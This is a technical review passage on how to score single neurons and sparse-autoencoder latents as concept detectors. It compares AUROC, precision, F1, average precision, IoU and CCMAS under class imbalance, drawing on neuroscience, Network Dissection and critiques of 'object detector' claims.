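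Britten and colleagues obtained this result under favourable conditions. They matched the position, size, speed and direction of the motion to each neuron, and they excluded cells with no preference for a direction. Both directions were equally common, so the study does not test how well a neuron detects something rare. A neuron also needed fewer moving dots when the counting window was longer. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, point out that such an estimate depends on both the window and the number of neurons the observer reads, and that experimenters had often chosen both arbitrarily. Adding neurons helps less when their fluctuations are correlated. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* cites measured correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 during the motion task, enough to raise model-based estimates of the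 number of neurons behind a decision to between 50 and 100. The single-cell method remains in use, for example in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, which applies an ideal observer to single neurons in two other visual areas.

When we apply this method to an artificial network, the spread in responses has a different source. In 56 of the 216 experiments, Britten and colleagues showed the same dots on repeated trials for at least part of the recording, and removing the variation between displays had no effect on their measurements. Most of the spread in the spike counts must therefore have come from the neuron itself. A unit in an artificial network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same text. The whole spread of $p(h \mid 1)$ and $p(h \mid 0)$ then comes from differences between the examples, so a researcher who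 collects other examples of French, or other negatives, can change a unit's likelihood ratio without changing the network.

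## Testing the evaluation metrics on known cases

When a concept is rare and a unit is inactive on most inputs, the common metrics can disagree about how well the unit detects it. A unit with only two values, on and off, shows why, because its recall, its false positive rate and the concept's prevalence determine every metric.

### A unit that is either on or off

Let $R$ be the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative. The positive wins if the unit is on for it and off for the negative, which has probability $R(1-F)$. The two tie if the unit is on for both or off for both. With ties counted as half,

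$$\mathrm{AUROC} = R(1-F) + \tfrac12\big[RF + (1-R)(1-F)\big] = \frac{1 + R - F}{2}$$

A narrow unit that is on for half of all French tokens and for nothing else has an AUROC of 0.75, although every positive call is correct. A broad unit that is on for 95% of French tokens and 5% of the others has an AUROC of 0.95. If one token in 1,000 is French, then in a million tokens the narrow unit detects 500 of the 1,000 French ones with no false alarms. The broad unit detects 950 but raises 49,950 false alarms, so its precision is about 2%. The broad unit is the better detector only if detecting one more French token is worth at least about 111 more false alarms.

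| Prevalence | Unit | AUROC | Precision | F1 | Average precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | narrow | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 50% | broad | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1% | narrow | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 1% | broad | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | narrow | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | broad | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

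The last column is Pearson's correlation between the unit's value and the label. When both take only the values 0 and 1, it equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, as *Plus ça change*, a paper on where proteins end up in the cell, notes. On balanced data, the broad unit does better on every metric in the table except precision. At a prevalence of 1% or less, it does better only on AUROC. The ranking on F1 reverses at a prevalence of about 5%.

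The AUROC of an on-off unit also depends partly on how ties are counted. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, points out that a binary predictor has only one threshold, so its ROC curve has only one point besides the two corners. Ties contribute a third of the narrow unit's 0.75. If ties counted as losses, the narrow unit would score 0.50 and the broad unit 0.90.

### Why F1 and average precision do not travel

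By Bayes' rule, precision depends on the prevalence as well as on recall and the false positive rate:

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The baselines for F1 and average precision also depend on the prevalence $\pi$. A unit that accepts every example gets an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which serves as the F1 baseline. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore below the baseline on a balanced test set, but about thirty times the baseline at a prevalence of 1%. For average precision, the baseline is $\pi$. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the precision-recall curve always ends at a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. If a table ranks one unit's F1 on "French" in one corpus against another unit's F1 on "Spanish" in a second corpus, the ranking may mostly reflect how common each language is in its corpus.

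Rescaling precision can remove its dependence on prevalence, but the rescaled score can be high even when most positive calls are wrong. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, discuss precision gain, $(P-\pi)/((1-\pi)P)$, which is 0 for a unit that accepts everything and 1 for perfect precision. Substituting the formula for $P$ reduces it to $1 - F/R$, which does not depend on prevalence. The broad unit therefore has a precision gain of 0.95 at every prevalence, including the one where 98% of its positive calls are wrong. Siblini et al. also find the area under the gain curve hardly usable when the imbalance is extreme.

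It is safer to report ordinary precision along with the prevalence it applies to. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting the precision of one operating point against prevalence on a logarithmic axis. Its example classifier has 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so by the formula above its precision is 86% when one example in 100 is positive, 38% at one in 1,000 and 6% at one in 10,000. The plot covers only one threshold, so it can't replace a curve over all thresholds. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) applies the same relation at every recall, which lets a researcher predict the whole precision-recall curve at a new prevalence from the old recall and false positive rates. Like correcting a calibrated intercept, this works only if the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same.

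### The case for AUROC

Papers on machine learning often advise using the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute this as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024). They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and 135 of the other 257 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

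Their own argument starts from a formula for each area. Draw a threshold $t$ at random from the activations of the positive examples, and let $A(t)$ be the share of all examples above it. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \mathrm{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

AUROC and average precision both penalise false positives. Average precision divides the penalty by $A(t)$, which is small at high thresholds, so false positives near the top of the ranking lower it far more than those further down. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tokens are French. If the highest activation belongs to an English token and the second highest to a French one, swapping them raises average precision by 0.05. If the last of the ten French tokens is at rank 1,000, moving it up one place raises average precision by 0.000001. Each swap raises AUROC by 0.00001.

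McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve depends on which errors matter, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful or the classifier's use is not yet known, and the precision-recall area when only the highest scores lead to action, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive tests. A detector for a rare concept usually resembles the second case. If it runs at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, it uses only the top of the ranking, and that part of the ROC curve can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

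They also reject the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high on rare classes, because only the differences between scores matter when comparing models. This argument is weaker for single units, since a researcher deciding whether a unit is good enough to call a French detector cares about the score itself. The differences can also mislead, since the broad unit's AUROC is 0.20 higher than the narrow unit's at every prevalence.

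However, McDermott and colleagues' warning about subgroups applies directly to a search through units. Suppose a concept is common in one kind of text and rare in another. They prove that if the concept is rare enough in the second kind, and the scores there are calibrated, the single correction that most improves average precision will lie within the first kind. They also simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly keeping whichever of 15 random reorderings had the best overall score. Selecting by the area under the precision-recall curve lowered the AUROC within the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both groups. The effect was mild and mixed on four real datasets, where the groups' prevalences were closer together. A search for the unit with the highest average precision on "insult" could therefore favour one that works on forum posts, where insults are common,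 over one that also works on news. Computing the metric separately for each kind of text would reveal this.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) raises a more basic objection from medicine, arguing that the rates on the ROC curve are irrelevant to choosing a treatment. A doctor needs the probability of illness given a score above the threshold, whereas the curve gives the probability of such a score given illness. This is right about the area under the curve, and about a curve reported without the prevalence. But if the prevalence is known, Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other, so a point on the curve informs the decision. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) similarly defend AUROC as a useful metric that shouldn't be the only one, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, a reply to a different critique.

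### Eighteen metrics and two altered sets of labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how metrics behave on actual neurons. They collected 18 metrics, most of them from 19 earlier studies, and altered the labels in ways that should lower any score. They use the concept as the predictor, which swaps precision and recall compared with using the unit as the classifier. They note in an appendix that this choice is arbitrary, and they also define the opposite versions, which they call "inverse". Their "AUC" measures how well the concept label separates active from inactive inputs. The AUROC and average precision of a unit used as a classifier are their "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC".

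The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. With the unit as the classifier, half of its correct positive predictions now count as false positives, so precision halves and recall stays about the same. The extra-labels test gives positive labels to random negatives until the number of positives doubles, which imitates a description that is too general. Recall then roughly halves, and precision doesn't fall.

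A metric succeeds on a neuron if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues required a drop on over 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran them in eight settings, with the datasets' own labels:

- an image transformer trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs: 1,400 output neurons, including 400 constructed for broader classes
- ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet: 2,048 neurons from its last block
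- ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places: 365 output neurons
- the same network: 512 neurons from its last block
- a network with a layer trained to detect 112 labelled features of birds, such as wing colour: the 112 neurons of that layer
- linear probes for the same 112 features on the image model CLIP
- GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI: the output neurons for the 500 most common tokens
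- GPT-2-XL, a larger version: the corresponding output neurons.

They also simulated ideal units that match a concept perfectly, using five concept frequencies from 49.9% down to 0.01% of inputs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score dropped, first for real neurons and then for ideal units.

| Metric, in the terms used here | Name in the paper | Missing labels | Extra labels |
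|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 |
| Jaccard index | IoU | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8 / 60 | 70.4 / 69.7 |
| Balanced accuracy, $(1+R-F)/2$ | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 / 60 | 99.5 / 100 |
| Balanced accuracy, roles swapped | Balanced accuracy | 98.7 / 100 | 53.7 / 60 |
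| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8 / 60 | 100 / 100 |
| AUROC, roles swapped | AUC | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60 |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 |
| Average precision, roles swapped | AUPRC | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | Correlation (T&R) | 87.8 / 100 | 60.3 / 43.6 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation | 64.1 / 67.2 | 49.2 / 44.1 |
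| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | Spearman correlation (T&R) | 80.0 / 100 | 59.8 / 19.7 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 |
| Mean activation on positives minus mean on negatives | MAD | 59.8 / 60 | 99.3 / 100 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | WPMI | 95.9 / 100 | 58.8 / 100 |

The five metrics that pass the tests are F1, the Jaccard index, correlation, cosine similarity and average precision with the roles swapped. F1 and the Jaccard index $J$ always rank units identically, because $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$. Precision never falls when labels are added, so it can't be used to detect that a unit misses half of a concept.

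Oikarinen and colleagues write that "AUC" is biased towards concepts that are too general. When a unit is used as a classifier, the bias is instead towards concepts that are too specific, because AUROC fails the missing-labels test and hardly penalises false alarms on a rare concept. The "AUPRC" that passes also differs from a unit's average precision. With yes-or-no labels, it equals precision times recall, plus a term that is negligible for a unit that is rarely active.

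They call ordinary average precision borderline because it fails the extra-labels test on ideal units at only one concept frequency, 49.9%. Doubling the positive labels at that frequency makes 99.8% of all inputs positive. The baseline for average precision is the fraction of inputs that are positive, so almost any unit scores close to 1 on such a label. Average precision passes every time at frequencies of 10% and below, so this failure is no reason to avoid it for a rare concept.

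### Why rare concepts cause most failures

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to imbalance, and the on-off formula shows how this works for AUROC. Take an ideal unit that is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and delete half of the labels. Recall is still 1, and the false positive rate is now $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$, so AUROC falls by half of that:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Fall in AUROC | Fall in F1 | Fall in average precision |
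|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.166 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.000025 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the 0.1% row, half of the unit's positive predictions are wrong after the deletion, yet its AUROC is 0.99975. Tests of sparse autoencoder latents on synthetic data also show near-perfect AUROC alongside a lower F1. Accuracy fails for a related reason, because most of it comes from inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. Rank correlation depends mostly on the order of those same inputs. The difference in mean activation, which is related to the selectivity indices that researchers use for image networks, averages the false positives over a huge number of negatives, so they have little effect on it.

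The real neurons follow the same pattern. In the missing-labels test, AUROC fell for every neuron on the bird features, which are each present in at least 5% of the pictures. On ImageNet classes, which each cover 0.1% of the pictures, it fell by more than 0.001 for only 21% of the image transformer's output neurons. This share depends heavily on the size of the drop required. In a similar run, it was 78% with a required drop of 0.0001 and 4% with 0.01. So AUROC usually falls, as it should, but by an amount that sampling noise could easily hide.

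This insensitivity can be useful when some positives are unlabeled. For example, some researchers test a description of a neuron by generating pictures from it and using ordinary photographs as negatives, although some of the photographs also show the concept. If half of the true positives in a test set have no label, a perfect unit will have an average precision of about 0.5, while its AUROC will barely change. A low average precision is therefore weak evidence against a unit when labels are known to be incomplete.

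The pass marks are averages, and some include a poor result. F1 dropped for only 57% of the output neurons in the network trained on places, compared with 96% or more in the other settings. The correct concept is unknown for neurons inside the two ResNets, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest Jaccard index, which gives that metric and F1 an advantage. Both language settings use output neurons, which predict a known token. None of the eight settings includes a sparse autoencoder, so the pass rates may not apply to autoencoder latents, although the arithmetic of imbalance still does. Random deletion seems to be a fair substitute for real subclasses. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced a broad ImageNet class with its largest subclass, AUROC fell for 54% of neurons, compared with 52% under random deletion.

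### Units whose concept is known

Passing the two tests is only a minimum, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each metric could pick out the right concept. An output neuron of an image classifier has a known concept, the class it was trained to predict. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept. For 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They measured how well each metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0. They tuned thresholds on 5% of the neurons and tested on the rest, in ten settings, some of which used labels from a model instead of people.

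| Metric, in the terms used here | Average over ten settings |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| Average precision, roles swapped | 0.84 |
| F1 and Jaccard index | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.76 |
| Average precision | 0.69 |
| Precision (the paper's "recall") | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 0.09 |

Precision scored a nearly perfect 0.999 when the candidates were the 1,000 separate ImageNet classes. Adding broader classes and their neurons cut its score to 0.08. A spaniel neuron's precision is at least as high for a broader label as for its own, as with the pet neuron tested on "animal".

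Average precision also did badly in that setting, at 0.11, while AUROC reached 0.81. For the bird neurons, average precision was 0.40 and AUROC was 0.90. A likely explanation is that the baseline for average precision rises with a label's prevalence, so a wrong label that is common can score higher than a right label that is rare. AUROC has a baseline of 0.5 for every label. Raw average precision can therefore be worse than AUROC for comparing labels of very different prevalence, even though it is much better at exposing false alarms on any one rare label.

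Correlation ranked first, but the test favored it because the image classifiers' outputs were probabilities, trained to be near 1 on the right class and near 0 elsewhere. A high correlation with a yes-or-no label requires this pattern, but a hidden unit is not trained toward such a target. For example, a latent might be active on every French token and on no others, with activations on French whose standard deviation equals their mean. It is a perfect classifier at a threshold of zero, but if French is rare, its correlation with the label is only about 0.71. The narrow unit, which misses half of all French tokens, has the same correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

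Cosine similarity has the more serious weakness of depending on the unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird neurons lowered their cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 and changed no other metric. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the means, so it avoids this problem and is the better of the two.

### Sampling half the test set from the top

Labelling every token takes a lot of work, and a random sample contains few tokens on which a sparse unit is active. Some studies therefore take half of the test examples from the highest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this sampling with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both tests on a full sample, but with this sampling it failed the extra-labels test, and its average on known concepts fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

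Top-and-random sampling reveals low precision, at least among the highest activations, but hides low recall. Suppose the prevalence is 0.1% and the narrow unit is tested on 25 tokens on which it is on and 25 random tokens. The first 25 are all French. The random tokens will almost certainly be negatives on which the unit is off, since the chance that they include even one missed French token is about 1%. On this sample the unit has perfect precision, perfect recall and a correlation of 1, although it misses half of all French tokens. The broad unit's errors do show up in such a sample, because about 98% of the tokens on which it is on are not French. This sampling also makes positives far more common than they are in ordinary text, which raises F1 and average precision.

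Weighting each example by the number of tokens it represents removes the bias, as Oikarinen and colleagues note, but with a sample this small the estimate is still very noisy. In a million tokens, each random token stands for about 40,000, so a single missed French token in the random sample would count as 40,000 misses, when the true number is 500. Seeing about ten misses would take 20,000 random tokens. Measuring recall separately, on French text collected without looking at the unit, and using the random tokens for the false positive rate is usually less work.

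### What to report together

Lipton and colleagues observe that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone. A unit with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. Precision and recall are still hard to interpret without the prevalence, the share of examples that are positive. A report on a single unit should therefore give the prevalence in the test set and, for a detector, the prevalence expected in use.

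The evaluation should also include a curve. A precision-recall curve shows the false alarms on a rare concept if a line marks the prevalence. An ROC curve with a logarithmic axis for the false positive rate makes it easier to recalculate precision for other prevalences. For a sparse latent, the curve should mark the last point before examples with zero activation count as positive calls. If the evaluation also includes AUROC, the share of positives with an activation of exactly zero shows how much of the AUROC may come from ties.

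Finally, the report should give results at one threshold, chosen on other data, with an interval for each rate. Suppose a test set has 100 French tokens and 20,000 others, and a unit accepts 80 of the French tokens and 20 of the others. French tokens make up 0.5% of this set, and precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. The 95% confidence intervals are 71% to 87% for recall and 0.06% to 0.15% for the false positive rate. In text where one token in 1,000 is French, the estimated precision is 44%, with a range of roughly 32% to 59% when the ends of the two intervals are combined. These intervals assume independent tokens. When many tokens come from the same document, the researcher should resample whole documents instead, which usually gives wider intervals.

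## Studies of single units in image networks

Researchers scored single units of image networks against labels years before they did the same with language models, and the practice of calling such units "detectors" comes largely from that work. In an early case, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network without labels and found that one of its neurons responded to human faces.

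### The face neuron

Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They call it a sparse autoencoder, but its units are neurons in the sense used here because it learned from images, not from another network's activations. To look for a face neuron, they collected 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces from one photograph collection and the rest were assorted objects from ImageNet. For each neuron, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations and kept the best accuracy. They did the same for human bodies and cat faces, with the same share of positives.

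| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The figures for bodies and cats differ by up to 0.6 points from one part of the paper to another. A linear filter here is a patch from a training image, and its score is its cosine similarity to the test image.

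An accuracy of 81.7% does not determine the neuron's recall or false positive rate. When 35% of the images show faces, the neuron could reach that accuracy with 48% recall and no false positives, or with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 28%. In the second case, it would be nearly useless for finding faces in a collection where they are rare.

Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and the threshold on the images they used to report the accuracy. This probably matters little, because chance variation in accuracy over 37,000 images is only about 0.2 points, and picking the best of a million neurons would add only about one point by chance. A more serious concern is that the faces and the other objects came from different collections. A neuron could do well by responding to how the face photographs are framed, and the 74% accuracy of a fixed image patch suggests that simple cues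 are enough for part of the task. However, when Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard program found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so most of its advantage over the simple filters depended on having faces in the training images.

### Network Dissection, step by step

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, extended this kind of test from three concepts to 1,197, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They combined several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden. Most of its labels are masks, which mark the exact pixels that belong to a concept. Since a channel of a convolutional network gives a grid of activations for each image, its high activations can also mark a region. The method compares the two regions:

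1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's grid of activations for each.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at 0.5% of all grid positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the mask, using interpolation to fill in the values between grid points.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the pixels marked by both the channel and the mask, and divide by the number marked by at least one of them.
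6. Give the channel the concept with the highest ratio, and call it a detector if the ratio is above 0.04.

The ratio in step 5 is the intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard index. If $M(x)$ is the region that the channel marks in image $x$ and $L(x)$ is the concept's mask, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

The two sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so images with large regions count more. Both sums leave out images with no labels in the concept's category, because the original collections did not all label the same things.

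The fixed 0.5% in step 2 limits the score. For a channel that also marks 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count for a given concept, the table shows the highest possible IoU, and the precision and recall over pixels that an IoU of exactly 0.04 implies.

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Precision at IoU 0.04 | Recall at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
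| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |

Under this rule, no channel can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, however closely it follows the concept. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a channel can qualify even if 92% of the pixels it marks are wrong. Its IoU would still be 16 times that of a channel that marks pixels at random. Counting pixels is also a harsh test, since a channel that responds to the wheels of every bus would miss most bus pixels but could be very good at finding pictures with buses. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore evidence of a connection between a channel and a concept, but much too weak to show that the channel detects the concept. IoU passed both label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, so the fixed quantile and the low IoU threshold are weaker parts of the method than IoU itself.

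Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking. They also tested whether single channels are more interpretable than mixtures of channels. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They then applied a random rotation to get 256 new directions, each a mixture of the old channels. The rotated layer carries the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that units are much more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions.

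Human raters gave the labels moderate support. For 194 of the 256 channels, raters had agreed with a description written by a person. They accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of these channels, while a second group of raters accepted the human description for 91%. The raters saw only the 15 images that most activated each channel, so they could judge a label's precision but not its recall.

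### The dispute over object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, conclude that there are none. They describe a 2015 criterion from Zhou and colleagues, under which a unit is an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 most activating images show the same thing. Gale and colleagues applied a version of it to thousands of units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For each unit, they counted how many of the top 60 images belonged to the most common class.

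Unit 1199 of layer fc6, one of AlexNet's last hidden layers, easily meets the criterion, because 59 of its top 60 images show Monarch butterflies. But at the threshold that selects only those 60 images, recall is only 5%, because the dataset has 1,241 images of Monarchs. The unit's activation is zero on 72 of them.

That 5% is weak evidence against the unit, because 60 images can't include more than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs. Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The maximum was 0.82, but about 99% of the images above this threshold were not Monarchs. This high share of wrong images is also largely due to how the threshold was set. Only 0.17% of the images are Monarchs, and informedness doesn't depend on prevalence, so a false positive rate of 10% lowers it by only 0.10 while adding 72,000 wrong images.

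The recall a unit reaches before its first false alarm is better evidence. The highest value for any unit was 8%, for another Monarch unit in layer fc7. At least one image of something else therefore activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did. A single mislabelled photograph could cause such a result, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the positive calls to be wrong.

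They accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that at some threshold the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means recall and precision both above 50%. The figures above describe thresholds near the two ends of the fc6 unit's range, so they don't show whether it meets this standard, but a precision-recall curve would.

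Gale and colleagues then tested 49 units from three networks that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. On average, each unit activated more on buses than on other images. But at most 58 of any unit's 100 most activating images were buses, and the unit with the highest IoU in one of the networks had none in its top 100. The test is not entirely fair to Network Dissection, because it scores whole images instead of pixels and because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a negative even if it shows a bus. Unlabelled buses could lower the precision of a good detector, but they are unlikely to explain a precision of zero.

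### Maypoles, chainsaws and orangutans

Another common measure compares average activations. If $\mu_A$ is a unit's mean activation on images of class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its mean on all other images, the class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) is

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted this formula from neuroscience and applied it to the class with the highest mean activation. For a unit with no negative activations, the result ranges from 0, when the two means are equal, to 1, when only images of class $A$ activate the unit.

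Unit 0 of AlexNet's layer fc7 has a CCMAS of 0.813 for "maypole", but the most common class among its 100 most activating images is "orangutan", with a precision of only 0.14. Gale and colleagues use this unit to show how far the measures can diverge, and the two values are arithmetically compatible.

A CCMAS of 0.813 means that the average maypole image activates the unit 9.7 times as strongly as the average image of anything else. A unit can get this score and still have low precision, because the second average is taken over ImageNet's 999 other classes. Suppose that all classes are the same size, and that a unit has the same positive activation for every image in 104 classes, including maypoles, and zero activation for the rest. Its mean on the other classes is then 103/999 of its mean on maypoles, which gives a CCMAS of 0.813. The other 103 classes get the same score, and only one in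 104 of the images that activate the unit is a maypole, a precision of about 1%. The actual unit shows some of this pattern, since its CCMAS for "chainsaw" is 0.808. Across the fc7 units that Gale and colleagues examined, CCMAS averaged 0.848 for the highest class and 0.831 for the second highest.

The top 100 images depend on the unit's highest activations, not on class averages. A few orangutan photographs with unusually high activations are enough to make "orangutan" the most common class in the top 100, even if the unit's activation is zero on most orangutan photographs. So "maypole" can have the highest mean activation while "orangutan" has the largest share of the top images, and the unit is a poor detector of both.

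For a unit that is either on or off, with recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{R-F}{R+F}$$

This depends only on the ratio of $R$ to $F$, so a unit with low recall can still have a high CCMAS. A unit that is on for one image of a class and for nothing else scores 1, as Gale and colleagues also point out. CCMAS also doesn't account for prevalence. When a class makes up one image in 1,000, an on/off unit needs a CCMAS above 0.998 for more than half of its positive calls to be correct. The plain difference $\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}$ nearly always passed the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, but dividing it by the sum of the means makes that test harder to pass. If a unit is on for exactly the right images, labelling enough random negatives as positive to double the number of positive labels halves $R$ but leaves CCMAS at 1.

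CCMAS can also be far too low. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit with high activations on every class but slightly higher ones on one class. All of its top images belong to that class, yet its CCMAS is 0.06.

CCMAS uses every image, needs no threshold and does not depend on a few extreme activations, so it suits a study of average preferences across a whole network. Morcos and colleagues used it for that purpose, but noted that it measures information imperfectly, because a unit with a little information about every class would score low. Precision among the top images shows what the strongest activations mean. It needs labels for only 60 or 100 images per unit, and it immediately shows that unit 0 of fc7 is not a maypole detector. For a claim that a unit detects a class, top-image precision is more relevant than CCMAS, but recall should be measured too.

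Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to a network by setting units to zero one at a time and measuring the damage. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, more selective units mattered less, with a rank correlation of −0.43. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also reports that removing selective channels from a trained ResNet-50 does less harm than removing random ones. But overall accuracy can conceal damage to one class, since completely losing one of 1,000 equally common classes would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points. Gale and colleagues cite a study in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt the corresponding classes more than others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) add in *Selectivity considered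 harmful* that removing a unit tests only whether a trained network uses it, not whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore changed the training to discourage selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes impairs them.

### What the lower activations match

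Network Dissection ignores all but the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) examined the rest in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They used a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts with the highest IoU. The concepts can be joined by "and", "or" and "and not", as in "black or blue or sky". The table gives results for the last layer of ResNet-18. A range counts as unspecialised if the search also produces its description for an untrained network.

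| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with an unspecialised description |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the best IoU and the least informative descriptions, often combinations of colours such as "black or blue or grey" that apply to nearly every image. Like F1, IoU has a baseline that rises with the prevalence of the label and the share of inputs the unit marks, so a broad description of a wide range can score well without a real match. La Rosa and colleagues showed this by running the same search on an untrained network.

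The middle ranges often had specific descriptions that differed from the one for the top range. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, while another matched streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic over the full range of activations, compared with 31% in an earlier study of the highest activations alone. They call this count subjective. The two figures are also hard to compare because a unit with five descriptions has more chances to include an unrelated one, and five independent chances of 31% would give an 84% chance of at least one.

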